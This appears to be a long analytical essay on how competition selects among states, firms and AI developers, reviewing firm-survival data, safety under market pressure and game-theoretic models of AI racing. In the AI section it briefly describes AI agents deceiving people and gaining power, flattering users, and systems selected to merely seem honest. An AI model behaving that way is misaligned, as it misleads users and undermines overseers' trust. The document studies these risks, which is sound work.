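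Voters don't always favour peace, though. *When Democracies Choose War* points out that domestic pressure arguably pushed President McKinley into war with Spain in 1898, although Spain did not threaten the existence of the United States. The United States is a difficult case for Rendall in general, because he describes it both as a democracy and as a power whose expansionist beliefs helped it to the top. He can say that international competition outweighed domestic politics there, but unless he can predict which will be stronger, his theory fits either result.

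Rendall supports his argument mainly with historical examples and other scholars' findings, but he uses figures to dispute Fazal's view that democracy does not explain the decline in state deaths. She notes that the number of lasting rivalries rose by about 35% after the Second World War. Rendall replies that the number of states rose by much more, so rivalries became proportionally rarer, and that they are very rare between democracies. This supports his view, but Western European democracies were also US allies protected by American nuclear weapons, which could explain much of the peace between them.

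A stronger test would start with every state that had a realistic chance of becoming a great power, including those that failed. Without the failures, we can't tell whether expansion raises a state's chances or is simply common among the few that got lucky. Researchers would judge how expansionist each state was before learning whether it succeeded. Paraguay would be worth including as a smaller case, because it went to war with Brazil and Argentina in the 1860s and lost a large part of its population.

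### States that give up independence

Rendall's argument still treats survival as something that nearly every state achieves and most people value, but some governments have voluntarily ended their own state by merging it with others. Joseph Parent's book *Uniting States* argues, consistent with realism, that states merge only when they face a severe, lasting and roughly equal threat from outside. Union is then an extreme form of balancing, in which states give up their independence to protect something they value more.

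Schwartz (2019), in *Domestic Politics as an Explanation for Voluntary Union*, tests this against the United Arab Republic, which Egypt and Syria formed in 1958 and Syria left in 1961. Parent left it out because he considers a union between unequal states involuntary, but Schwartz points out that Syria, the weaker state, pressed for the union. Iraq coveted Syria's territory, and the CIA had plotted against its government. Syria had also had four military coups since 1949, and some of its politicians feared a communist takeover. Schwartz finds that these internal threats and the ambitions of particular politicians and officers were also critical.

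One case is enough to refute the claim that only external threats cause unions, but not to establish how often domestic motives are decisive. The Syrian case also fits Rendall's idea of two contests, since some Syrian leaders tried to secure their own position by giving up their state's independence.

Kadercan (2013), in *Making sense of survival*, argues that neorealists use "survival" in several senses without distinguishing them. He proposes asking what governing elites stand to lose, and focuses on regime stability and territorial integrity. Leaders in Syria could hope to protect themselves from rivals at home by giving up sovereignty. Nuclear weapons also complicate the idea of survival. Considine (2025), in *Thinking through and beyond survival in a nuclear age*, observes that survival in the nuclear age has come to depend on the threat of total annihilation.

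East Germany's decision to join West Germany is harder to explain as an attempt to preserve any part of the state, because it ceased to exist on 3 October 1990, according to Inkstick's *State Reformation Part I*. IACL-AIDC Blog's *German Reunification* describes how a negotiated treaty settled the terms, while West Germany's constitution stayed in force and applied to the whole country. Most East German institutions disappeared too, but the people gained a richer and freer country.

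Waltz allowed for states that dissolve themselves, and they do little to weaken his reasoning about selection. They leave the system, so the states that remain will mostly be ones that wanted to continue. But joining a union can also make a state's traits more influential. The American states that formed the United States gave up much of their independence, and institutions they had developed, such as written constitutions and elected governors, became part of a great power that other countries copied.

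## How strongly markets sort firms, and whether they punish caution

Waltz borrowed his idea of selection from economists who thought that markets weed out badly run firms. Sharman instead uses firms to argue that states have little to fear by comparison. He says that more than 10% of firms disappear each year, over a hundred times his estimate of the rate at which conquest permanently eliminates states. How strongly markets sort firms depends on the firms' size and on which ones disappear.

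### How often firms disappear

Sharman's figure is somewhat high for the United States in recent years. In *Business Exit During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2022), Crane, Decker and colleagues used Census Bureau data to calculate that about 7.5% of firms with employees closed each year between 2015 and 2018. These roughly 400,000 firms a year accounted for only about 2% of employment, because most were tiny.

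Young businesses close most often. The SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions About Small Business* (2026) gives average survival rates from 1994 to 2022 for new establishments, meaning single business locations with employees. The last column below converts these into yearly rates.

| Age reached | Share of all openings | Share of those that reached the previous age | Closures a year since the previous age |
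| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 years | 67.7% | 67.7% | 18% |
| 5 years | 49.2% | 72.7% | 10% |
| 10 years | 33.9% | 69.5% | 7% |
| 15 years | 25.5% | 76.1% | 5% |

(The averages cover slightly different sets of openings, so the columns don't multiply exactly.)

Selection alone could produce the falling closure rate, even if businesses don't learn with age. Suppose half of all new shops have a 25% chance of closing every year and the other half have a 3% chance. The overall rate starts at 14% and falls towards 3% as the weaker shops close.

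Size matters even more than age for survival. *Employer Firm Births and Deaths by Employment Size of Firm, 1989-2005* lists 565,745 firm deaths in 2004–05, only 263 of them among firms with 500 or more employees. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *Frequently Asked Questions about Small Business* (2014), the United States had 17,700 firms of that size in 2011. The years don't match, but the two figures suggest that about 1.5% of large firms died each year, a fifth of the rate for all firms.

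Large firms in trouble usually shrink rather than close. In a Bureau of Labor Statistics breakdown of job losses, firms with at least 1,000 employees accounted for 18.4% of all jobs lost but only 0.6% of the jobs lost at firms that closed. This is what Waltz expected of oligopolists, whose fortunes rise and fall but who seldom go bankrupt.

However, these statistics leave out most takeovers, because the Census Bureau does not count a firm as dead if its plants and offices stay open under a new owner. *The Mortality of Companies* (Daepp et al., 2015) includes takeovers and covers more than 25,000 publicly traded North American companies between 1950 and 2009. Half of the companies disappeared from stock market records within about ten years, or 6% to 7% a year, most commonly because of mergers and acquisitions. A large company is therefore much more likely to lose its independence than to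 close.

To apply the formula for the speed of selection to the 1.5% figure, suppose that 1.5% of large firms without some useful trait died each year, that no large firm with it died, and that the survivors all grew equally fast. The selection rate s would be about 0.015, and the trait would need about 290 years to spread from 10% of large firms to 90%. Selection would then be fifteen times faster than Sharman's figure allows for states, but only three times faster than the rate of state death between 1816 and 1945 allows. This is close to the upper limit for selection through closures alone, since in reality some firms with the trait would die too.

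Many firms die for reasons that have little to do with how well they are run, such as the industry they are in. Crane and colleagues estimate that closures of business locations were a quarter to a third above normal in the first year of the pandemic. Barber shops, nail salons and similar services lost over 100,000 more locations than usual, while grocery stores closed less often than usual.

### What firms need in order to survive and grow

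Economists long measured a plant's productivity by the value of what it sold relative to the labour, materials and equipment it used. Plants that scored higher on this measure were more likely to survive. But a plant can score well because it makes things cheaply or because its customers will pay high prices. Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008) separated these two causes in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency* by studying simple products such as bread, ready-mixed concrete and block ice, for which they had both quantities and prices.

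"Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency: Selection on Productivity or Profitability?" found that manufacturing plants that made more from the same inputs tended to charge less, so sales figures understated their efficiency. Efficiency and strong demand both helped plants survive, but demand mattered more. Markets therefore select for profitability, and efficiency is only one source of it. For example, a concrete plant with loyal local builders could outlast a more efficient one in a worse location.

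Large differences in efficiency also persist. Chad Syverson found that within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made nearly twice as much from the same inputs as one at the 10th percentile. If competition were as severe as the textbook model implies, few plants that unproductive would still be open.

Selection could also work through growth, if more productive firms expand faster than their competitors. Giovanni Dosi and colleagues tested this in *Productivity, Market Selection, and Corporate Growth* (2015), using data on manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States. A firm's productivity relative to its competitors only weakly predicted its sales growth, although firms whose own productivity was rising grew somewhat faster. In the terms of Price's equation, most of the improvement in industries came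 from change within firms, as they became more productive, rather than from selection, in which better firms outgrow worse ones.

A firm that makes the best decisions for its owners may still fail. Prajit Dutta and Roy Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, analysed a firm with uncertain earnings that fails when its cash runs out. Its owners want the highest total dividends, counting a dollar today as worth more than a dollar later. Their best policy is to keep a reserve up to a fixed limit and pay themselves everything above it. Because the reserve is limited, a long enough run of losses will eventually exhaust it, so the firm is certain to fail.

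A firm that keeps its earnings has a chance of lasting forever. If its average yearly profit is m, the variance of that profit is v and its present reserve is y, a standard approximation for the chance that it ever runs out of cash is

e^(−2my/v)

With an average profit of 1, a standard deviation of 5 (so v is 25) and a reserve of 10, the chance of eventual failure is about 45%. With a reserve of 50, it is about 2%. Eventually, nearly all the surviving firms will be ones that did not maximize profit for their owners, which is the opposite of what Friedman expected. This may take a very long time, but the model shows that competition can favour firms that protect themselves by holding large reserves. Such firms will not necessarily take equal care to protect anybody else.

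### Firms that pursue other aims

Worker-managed firms, which Rendall cites in his argument about democracies, are a practical test of whether firms must put profit first. Their workers elect the management and share the earnings, so they may prefer secure jobs to higher returns.

The best-known American examples were plywood cooperatives in the Pacific Northwest, some of which lasted for decades alongside conventional mills. When plywood prices fell, the cooperatives tended to cut their members' pay, while conventional mills cut jobs. Spain's Mondragon cooperatives, founded in the 1950s, grew into one of the largest business groups in the Basque Country.

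In *Are Worker-Managed Firms More Likely to Fail Than Conventional Enterprises?*, Gabriel Burdín (2014) compared the two kinds of firm using Uruguayan records from 1997 to 2009. After adjusting for differences such as size and industry, he found that worker-managed firms had a 29% lower risk of closing at any given time. Workers may be less willing to close a firm that provides their jobs, so its survival doesn't prove that it is efficient. Still, competition did not eliminate these firms for pursuing aims other than profit.

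These firms last well, yet they are rare. In *Governing the Firm* (2003), Gregory Dow attributes much of this rarity to the difficulty of creating them. Workers usually have little money to invest, and outside investors hesitate to finance a firm they won't control. An entrepreneur with a promising idea also has good reason to keep ownership rather than share it with future employees. A type of firm can therefore be rare because few people start one, even if those that exist do well. To show that competition punishes a trait, we need to know what happens to firms after they adopt it.

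### Competition and safety in practice

Vehicle inspection in New York State is a clear case of competition working against the public. Private garages test whether cars meet emission limits, and the state caps the price of a test. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Victor Bennett and three colleagues (2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars than expected given the cars' age and condition.

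Drivers want to pass emissions tests, and the people who breathe the exhaust don't choose the garage. Thomas Hubbard had earlier found that California drivers were about 30% more likely to return to a garage that had passed them than to one that had failed them. A strict garage therefore loses business to lenient ones even if no garage changes its conduct. Competition also gives the strict garage a reason to become lenient, so selection and change within firms both push testing toward leniency.

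American nuclear plants, however, are evidence that markets don't always punish caution. Beginning in the late 1990s, utilities sold about half of the country's reactors to companies that had to sell electricity at market prices. Regulators had previously let the utilities recover most of their costs, and critics feared that the new owners would skimp on safety. Catherine Hausman's *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) compares changes at the reactors that were sold with changes at those that weren't. Safety did not get worse after a sale, and on some measures it improved.

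The likely reason is that safer reactors also tended to be more profitable in this market. A reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, and faults that threaten safety often cause shutdowns. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found that deregulation and the consolidation of ownership that came with it raised reactors' operating performance by about 10%. Federal inspectors also remained on site and could order a plant to close. Hausman's measures include fires and workers' exposure to radiation, which are frequent enough to compare. No meltdowns happened, so these measures can't be used to determine directly whether the chance of one changed.

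Evidence from airlines suggests that lack of money can itself make a firm less safe. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Nancy Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits tended to precede higher rates of accidents and lesser incidents, especially at the smaller airlines. Competition reduces profits, so it could reduce safety indirectly. But accident rates in American aviation kept falling after 1978, when Congress freed airlines to set their own fares and routes. Better aircraft and federal safety rules evidently outweighed any harm from the extra competition.

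Jonathan Cohn and Malcolm Wardlaw (2016) found a similar pattern for workers in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*. Injury rates rose when companies carried more debt or their cash flow fell, and dropped when cash flow unexpectedly improved. Yet companies with more injuries were worth less. Managers who were short of money seem to have cut safety spending that would have paid for itself, since the saving was immediate and the cost came later.

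Field studies like these cannot easily separate the effect of competition from the effects of other differences between markets. Christoph Huber, Anna Dreber and colleagues (2023) addressed this with an experiment, *Competition and Moral Behavior*. They invited research teams to propose tests of whether competition makes people behave less morally, and randomly chose 45 of the 95 designs submitted. They then randomly assigned 18,123 online participants to one of the designs, and to either its competitive or its non-competitive version.

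Competition made behaviour slightly worse on average, by about a tenth of a standard deviation. If we picked one person who had faced competition and one who hadn't, the first would behave worse about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if competition made no difference. Results varied considerably between designs, more than chance would explain, so any one experiment could easily have been misleading.

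The experiment measured how people respond to competition in a short session, in which less scrupulous participants could not grow rich and take over the market. Competition could therefore change behaviour only slightly and still strongly affect which firms prevail, as at the garages, where customers return to the firms that break the rules.

### Safety that buyers can see

The English health service tried two versions of competition among hospitals, and they had opposite effects. In the 1990s hospitals competed for contracts with public purchasers, who could bargain over price. Waiting times were easy to observe, but nobody published hospitals' death rates. In *Competition and Quality* (2008), Carol Propper, Simon Burgess and Denise Gossage found that competition shortened waiting times and raised deaths among patients admitted with heart attacks. Hospitals apparently improved what purchasers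 could see by letting less visible aspects of care get worse.

From 2006 patients could choose their hospital and had more information about quality. The government fixed the price of each treatment, so a hospital could attract patients only by offering something they valued. In *Death by Market Power* (2013), Martin Gaynor, Rodrigo Moreno-Serra and Propper found that after the change, death rates fell more where hospitals faced more competition.

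New York's garages also faced a limit on prices, but competition among them made the service worse for the public. Hospitals and garages both competed on quality as their customers judged it, which meant survival for patients and a certificate for drivers. We can therefore better predict how competition will affect safety by asking who bears the danger, and whether that person chooses the supplier, than by counting competitors.

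Publishing information can help buyers, but it may reduce harm less than it first appears to. In 1998 Los Angeles County began requiring restaurants to display a hygiene grade in the window. Ginger Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, reported higher inspection scores, more business for cleaner restaurants and a 20% drop in hospital admissions for food poisoning. Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) re-examined the case in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*. They attributed the apparent health benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had raised admissions before grading began, and found no good evidence that grading made people healthier. Restaurants had a strong reason to improve their grades, and inspectors may have become more generous.

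Airline passengers can't inspect an engine, but they hear about crashes. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* that an airline's share price fell after crashes that were its fault, but not after other crashes. Part of the loss came from higher insurance premiums. After an accident, markets can thus punish a firm that endangered its customers, provided that accidents are frequent and public enough for people to judge who is careless.

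### Rare harm to outsiders

Markets are much worse at discouraging accidents that are very rare and mainly hurt people who are not customers. Suppose a company worth $1 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $100 billion in damage to outsiders. The expected damage is $100 million a year. But limited liability protects the owners' other property, so they can lose at most the $1 billion company, and their expected loss is only $1 million a year. A precaution that removed the risk for $10 million a year would be well worth it for society, but it would cost ten times the owners' expected loss.

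A competitor that skips the precaution has a 98% chance of going twenty years without an accident, and it can spend the savings on lower prices or expansion. If an accident would destroy the company, accidents would eliminate only about 0.1% of the less careful firms each year, and growing a tenth of a percentage point faster would make up for that. If the less careful firms grew one percentage point faster each year, they would need nearly 500 years to go from 10% of the industry to 90%. Careful firms would lose market share much faster if customers cared a great deal about the price or speed that carelessness makes possible.

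A company may keep its market position even after the harm it caused comes to light. Volkswagen put software into about 11 million diesel cars to make them appear cleaner in tests than on the road. The deception became public in 2015 and cost the company more than €30 billion, but Volkswagen remained one of the world's largest carmakers. Buyers had less reason to switch brands than if the brakes had been defective, because other people breathed most of the fumes.

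Rules can change who pays for harm and who chooses the inspector. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories hired the private auditors who checked their pollution, much as New York drivers choose their garages. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Esther Duflo and three colleagues (2013) describe an experiment in which some factories were instead randomly assigned an auditor paid from a central fund. Other inspectors repeated some of the measurements, and auditors later earned bonuses for accuracy. Auditors under the new system reported much more truthfully, and their factories reduced pollution. Because the reform changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from taking the choice of auditor away from the factories.

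American nuclear operators must belong to a common insurance pool that can charge all of them after a serious accident at any one plant, so each has a financial reason to worry about the others' safety. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, the industry founded an institute that inspects its members' plants. But the law caps total liability, so the operators would not pay the full cost of the worst accidents.

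Insurance can even reverse the direction of selection, as it did among oil and gas producers in Texas. Producers there could go bankrupt and leave the state to deal with their leaking wells, which gave careless firms an advantage over those that cleaned up after themselves. In 2001 the state extended a requirement for producers to obtain a bond, a guarantee from an insurer or bank to cover cleanup costs. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) reports that about 6% of producers left the market almost immediately. Most were small, and firms with poor environmental records were more likely to leave. Larger firms took over much of their production, and water contamination and other environmental problems decreased.

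A six percent exit rate in a single round is about four times the yearly death rate of large American firms, and this time firms that had done harm were more likely to exit. Guarantors could price the bonds because Texas had a long record of abandoned wells and the cost of plugging them. Insurers have much less evidence for pricing an accident that has never happened.

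## The argument that competition selects against safety-conscious AI developers

The idea that competition limits which technologies people can refuse predates the debate about AI companies. In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe asked how much choice societies have over technology. Historians who study one invention closely usually find a lot of choice, since engineers, customers and officials argue about its design and who should use it. Over centuries, those choices seem to matter less. Dafoe argued that both views can be right at their own scale, and proposed a mechanism, which he called military–economic adaptationism, to explain the long-run pattern. A society can reject a technology that would make it stronger, but if its rivals adopt the technology, it must eventually follow or lose ground.

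This filter works only on societies with rivals. Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, who had ended a long period of civil war and kept most foreigners out, let gunmaking stagnate for about two hundred years. After American warships arrived in 1853, Japan's rulers hurried to buy and build modern weapons.

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe 2019) brought this way of thinking to AI policy. At the time, analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last person or machine in a long chain of causes. They proposed a structural perspective, which focuses on the pressures that make a dangerous act likely. After an avalanche, they suggest, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

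Their main example is the Uber self-driving car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected her early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched that brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. Market competition and office politics both gave them a reason to switch off the brake, so the case can't show how much competition contributed.

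### States, developers and AI systems

Selection could act on three populations. Dafoe's filter acts on states and would favour governments that adopt powerful AI. Market competition acts on developers. A third process acts on AI systems, as users and companies keep some and discard others.

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) is about this third process. Hendrycks argues that natural selection operates on anything that competes and varies, and that pressure on companies and militaries will therefore produce AI agents that automate human roles, deceive people and gain power. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which he co-wrote, calls traits "selfish" if they expand the influence of AI systems at people's expense, whether or not the systems intend harm. By this definition, a program behaves selfishly if it takes over a task and leaves many people without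 work.

These populations can change in different directions. A cautious company might win most of the market and still fill it with assistants that flatter users, because flattery brings users back. AI systems also differ from wild animals because developers choose which ones to copy and train further, much as a breeder chooses dogs. Developers can select for honesty if they can measure it, but if they measure it badly, they may select for systems that merely seem honest.

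### What the argument about developers assumes

For developers, the argument needs five premises:

1. Safety work costs speed, money or capability.
2. Those costs lower a developer's standing with customers, investors or staff.
3. Standing decides which developers survive or set the pace.
4. Caution is a lasting trait of a company.
5. Nothing holds all developers to a common minimum.

The first premise holds partly because developers have limited chips and time. A chip can't train the next model while it is testing another for dangerous behaviour, and a month of checks before release delays sales by a month. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) builds its model on this trade-off. Firms in the model compete to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people, and they can't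 spend the same resources on both speed and safety.

But not all safety work is a pure cost. Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield pointed out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that customers, courts and regulators all give companies reasons to make safe products. Some safety research has also improved products. Training with human feedback, developed partly to make AI systems do what people want, helped turn erratic text generators into usable assistants. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of a model more than a hundred times its size without that training. This objection is strong for faults that customers notice, but much weaker for rare harm to people who aren't customers.

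*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes a simple case in which one company tests less in order to release sooner. This improves its expected position and worsens that of its competitors, who then feel pressure to test less too. Askell and her colleagues agreed that competition can lead companies to invest too little in safety, but they treated this as a cooperation problem that companies can sometimes solve. Companies are more likely to cooperate on safety if they trust one another, and if they all gain a lot when everyone is careful and lose a lot when no one is. It also helps if a company that cheats gains little and does little harm to the careful ones. Companies and governments can change some of these conditions, for instance by letting outsiders verify what a developer has done.

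### How much a lead decides

Many writers support the third premise by assuming that the first developer to build a sufficiently powerful system will win nearly everything. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that those willing to abandon safety may be the first to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. One round of competition would then be enough to put a reckless developer in charge. In most software markets, however, customers can switch to a product that arrives later, so a firm that is a few months late loses some sales but survives.

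Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, questions whether the race to build AI first is worth winning. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argued that people who fear a dangerous machine should at least consider preventing it from being built, as well as trying to build a safer one sooner. In a later Time essay, *Moving Too Fast on AI Could Be Terrible for Humanity*, Grace (2023) addresses the worry that if a safer lab pauses, the future may belong to a more reckless one. She answers that this is unlike an ordinary arms race, in which one side can pull ahead and win, because the eventual winner may be the AI itself. She compares developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. All of them could reach the riches by walking carefully, but someone may start to run for fear that a clumsier person will run first.

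Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, likewise reject the common comparison of the AI race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. They argue that racing is not in an actor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race.

These arguments show that developers have a choice, but they don't remove the selection problem, because developers disagree about the danger. If each one acts sensibly on its own estimate, the one with the lowest estimate will move fastest and may take the lead because it is the most optimistic. Persuading most developers that the danger is high therefore helps less than one might hope.

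### Company character or company position

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch (2021) gives a different reason to think that persuading individual developers isn't enough. He starts with a group of people walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the others keep going and the stray soon rejoins them, and it hardly matters who is in front. Critch calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, meaning that it tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. He thinks AI companies lower their safety standards through the same kind of process, because any company that keeps its standards falls behind.

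He illustrates the idea with several versions of a story in which companies automate themselves until people lose control of the economy. Companies replace managers first in one version and engineers first in another, but both versions end the same way because companies that automate less fall behind. Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who helped develop the concept, explained that it focuses on the structure of a market, including its monopolies, regulators and unions, rather than on what particular firms might do.

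Critch's argument supports the claim that competition erodes caution, but it fits badly with the claim that competition selects against cautious companies. If any company in the leading position would behave in much the same way, caution isn't a lasting trait, and selection can have little effect on it. In terms of Price's equation, the decline would come from change within firms. This matters because companies that cut their precautions under pressure may restore them when the pressure eases, but a cautious company that has gone out of business can't do so.

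Defenders of the fourth premise can reply that some features of a company are hard to change, such as its legal form, its founders' convictions and the kind of people who apply to work there. We could test this by ranking developers from most to least cautious and checking whether the order holds as competition intensifies. If all of them become less careful but the order stays the same, both accounts are partly right.

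Critch's story also relies on the first premise. A company could automate quickly and still make sure that its systems served its shareholders and customers, and it would fall behind only if those checks slowed it down.

### Who could set a common minimum

Laws that bind every company can stop companies from gaining an advantage by cutting corners. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that legislatures, agencies and courts can do this within a country, although regulators often lack money and expertise. Under anarchy, states have no equivalent institutions to constrain them.

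Developers might also set a minimum safety standard themselves. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that they work together on safety research, because fierce competition may otherwise distort their judgment of how much caution is worth. One anonymous expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers jointly own an insurance company and police one another through it, as American nuclear operators do to some extent. But another respondent warned that racing also leads companies to lobby for deregulation. Such lobbying could weaken the rules that would keep competition from rewarding carelessness.

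### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman 2013; journal version 2016) presents a simple model of the trade-off between safety and speed. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team draws a random capability between 0 and μ, then chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That team's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster.

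A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. A team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Beating a rival is worth es to it, because the project must also succeed. But lower safety adds ε to the risk of disaster in the 1/n of cases in which the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when es/μ = 1/n, so each team chooses

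s = μ/(en)

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. The table applies the model's formulas to the case μ = 1, in which capability and recklessness can affect the score equally.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams | Five teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full enmity (e = 1), nobody knows any capability | 50% | 80% |
| Full enmity, each team knows only its own | 67% | 83% |
| Full enmity, everyone knows everything | 67% | 83% |
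| Half enmity (e = 0.5), nobody knows any capability | 0% | 60% |
| Half enmity, each team knows only its own | 56% | 72% |
| Half enmity, everyone knows everything | 42% | 67% |

More teams and more enmity raise the risk in every row. Adding teams can lower the risk only when each team knows its own capability but not its rivals', and capability matters much more than recklessness. This is because weak teams take the biggest risks and are less likely to win against many rivals.

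In the model, the race is safest when no team knows how strong any team is, including itself. A team that knows it is weak has good reason to take risks. If every team's strength is public, the strongest team can be only as careful as its lead allows, and it cuts corners when the second team is close behind. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) revised this result in a model of states racing to use a dangerous military technology. Rivals who learn each other's strength may relax if the gap is wide or race harder if they are nearly level. On balance, the race in that model was safer when strengths were public than when each side knew only its own.

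All the teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model have the same motives, although the work is often cited for the idea that careless developers win. When each team knows only its own capability, stronger teams choose more safety and the strongest team wins, so the winner is also the most careful. The race is dangerous because every team has cut back on safety. The model describes how competition changes conduct, and it has no inherently cautious type of team for competition to select against.

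### When unsafe conduct spreads by imitation

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, do include different types of player. In their model, pairs of players from a population of 100 race each other for a large prize. Some players always follow safety procedures, some never do, and others start safely and then copy what their opponent did in the previous round. Ignoring the procedures saves money and makes a player faster, but may cause a setback that wipes out their winnings. Players tend to imitate those who earn more.

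The results depend on how far away the prize is. Suppose it is close, unsafe players are 1.5 times as fast as safe ones, and each unsafe player has a 60% chance of a setback. Two safe players each get half the prize on average. An unsafe player who meets a safe one wins unless there is a setback, so it has a 40% chance of winning. Finishing sooner makes the prize worth 1.5 times as much per round, so the unsafe player gets an average of 1.5 × 40%, or 0.6 of a prize, and the safe player gets nothing. Two unsafe players split this amount and get 0.3 each.

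Everyone would therefore be better off in a safe population (0.5) than in an unsafe one (0.3). But if half the population is unsafe, unsafe players average 0.45 and safe ones only 0.25, so players copy the unsafe ones. Han and colleagues call this the dilemma zone. With a speed advantage of s (which here means speed, not safety), the chance of a setback has to lie between

1 − 1/s and 1 − 1/(3s)

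for the dilemma to arise. For s = 1.5, that is between 33% and 78%. Above 78%, the setbacks are frequent enough to make players imitate the safe ones. Below 33%, unsafe conduct spreads and also raises the players' average payoff. If the prize is very far away, the income from each round matters more than winning, and safe conduct can prevail at a 60% risk too.

Imitation therefore does not always spread carelessness. The part of the result below 33% needs care, though, because the model measures welfare by what the players earn. Unsafe conduct that benefits every player could still be bad for society if it harms people outside the race. A handful of large companies also have far fewer examples to imitate than players in a population of 100.

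### What people did in the same kind of race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had people play a game of this kind. Pairs of participants chose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds, without knowing when the race would end. A safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe one 1.5 steps. A player's risk of losing everything rose with the share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

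The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and that people more willing to take risks would make more unsafe choices. The data supported neither prediction. They then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants. An opponent's unsafe choice nearly doubled the odds that a player would choose unsafely in the next round. Players who were ahead tended to be more careful, but that result was statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not in another.

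The experiment gives some support to both sides of the dispute about company character. A player's own previous choice predicted little once the researchers accounted for the opponent's choice and the state of the race, which supports Critch's emphasis on position. But players who began unsafely were more likely to choose unsafely later, which suggests a lasting trait. The researchers found these patterns by searching the data after their original predictions failed, so the patterns need confirmation. Also, unlike a company, a participant in a short game has no board, investors or laws to answer to.

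Fernández Domingos and Han used the results to revise the evolutionary model, adding players who start unsafely and then copy their opponent. When selection is fairly strong, players who always act unsafely prevail at the 10% risk, the new type prevails at 60%, and players who start safely and then copy prevail at 90%. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) puts language models in the same game, extends it to more than two companies, and reports that the models follow more extreme policies than people do.

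### Newer models of the race

Economists took up the subject in 2026 with richer models of firms. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues confirm that splitting an industry's resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and raises the risk of catastrophe. They also find that above a critical number of firms, all of them keep racing even though each expects to lose from reaching AGI. UChicago Harris (2026), the policy school where two of them work, explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always speeds up the race, but with few enough firms it can also make the race safer, because they put some of the extra resources into safety.

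Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calculates how much safety a month of delay must bring before a lab will accept it. Let N be the number of labs, r the monthly rate at which they discount future profits, κ the effect of a month's head start on the odds of winning, and π the prize's share of the industry's value. A common rule for all labs would accept another month if it lowered the total hazard by at least r. A racing lab accepts it only if the reduction is at least

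Nr + κ(N − 1)π

The first term is larger than r because each lab counts only its own share of the damage its speed may cause. The second appears because delay gives rivals a better chance of winning the prize. With Gan's figures for three labs, the threshold is about 8.3% a month, compared with 0.25% under a common rule. The labs then pass through the most dangerous stage of development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule would lengthen this stage to 69 months and reduce the chance to 6%.

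Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose κ so that labs in the model would race at that speed. The calculation shows what would follow if competition were that strong. It doesn't test whether competition is that strong, so these figures are not forecasts. Delay also helps only because safety research continues in the meantime. If that research yielded nothing, labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following a common rule.

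Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change their speed at any time while safety research advances steadily. The danger depends on how far the leading firm gets ahead of safety. If the danger is low, both firms race. If it is high, both hold back without a government forcing them to, because a disaster would end their profits. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last, and which one occurs depends heavily on what each firm expects of the other.

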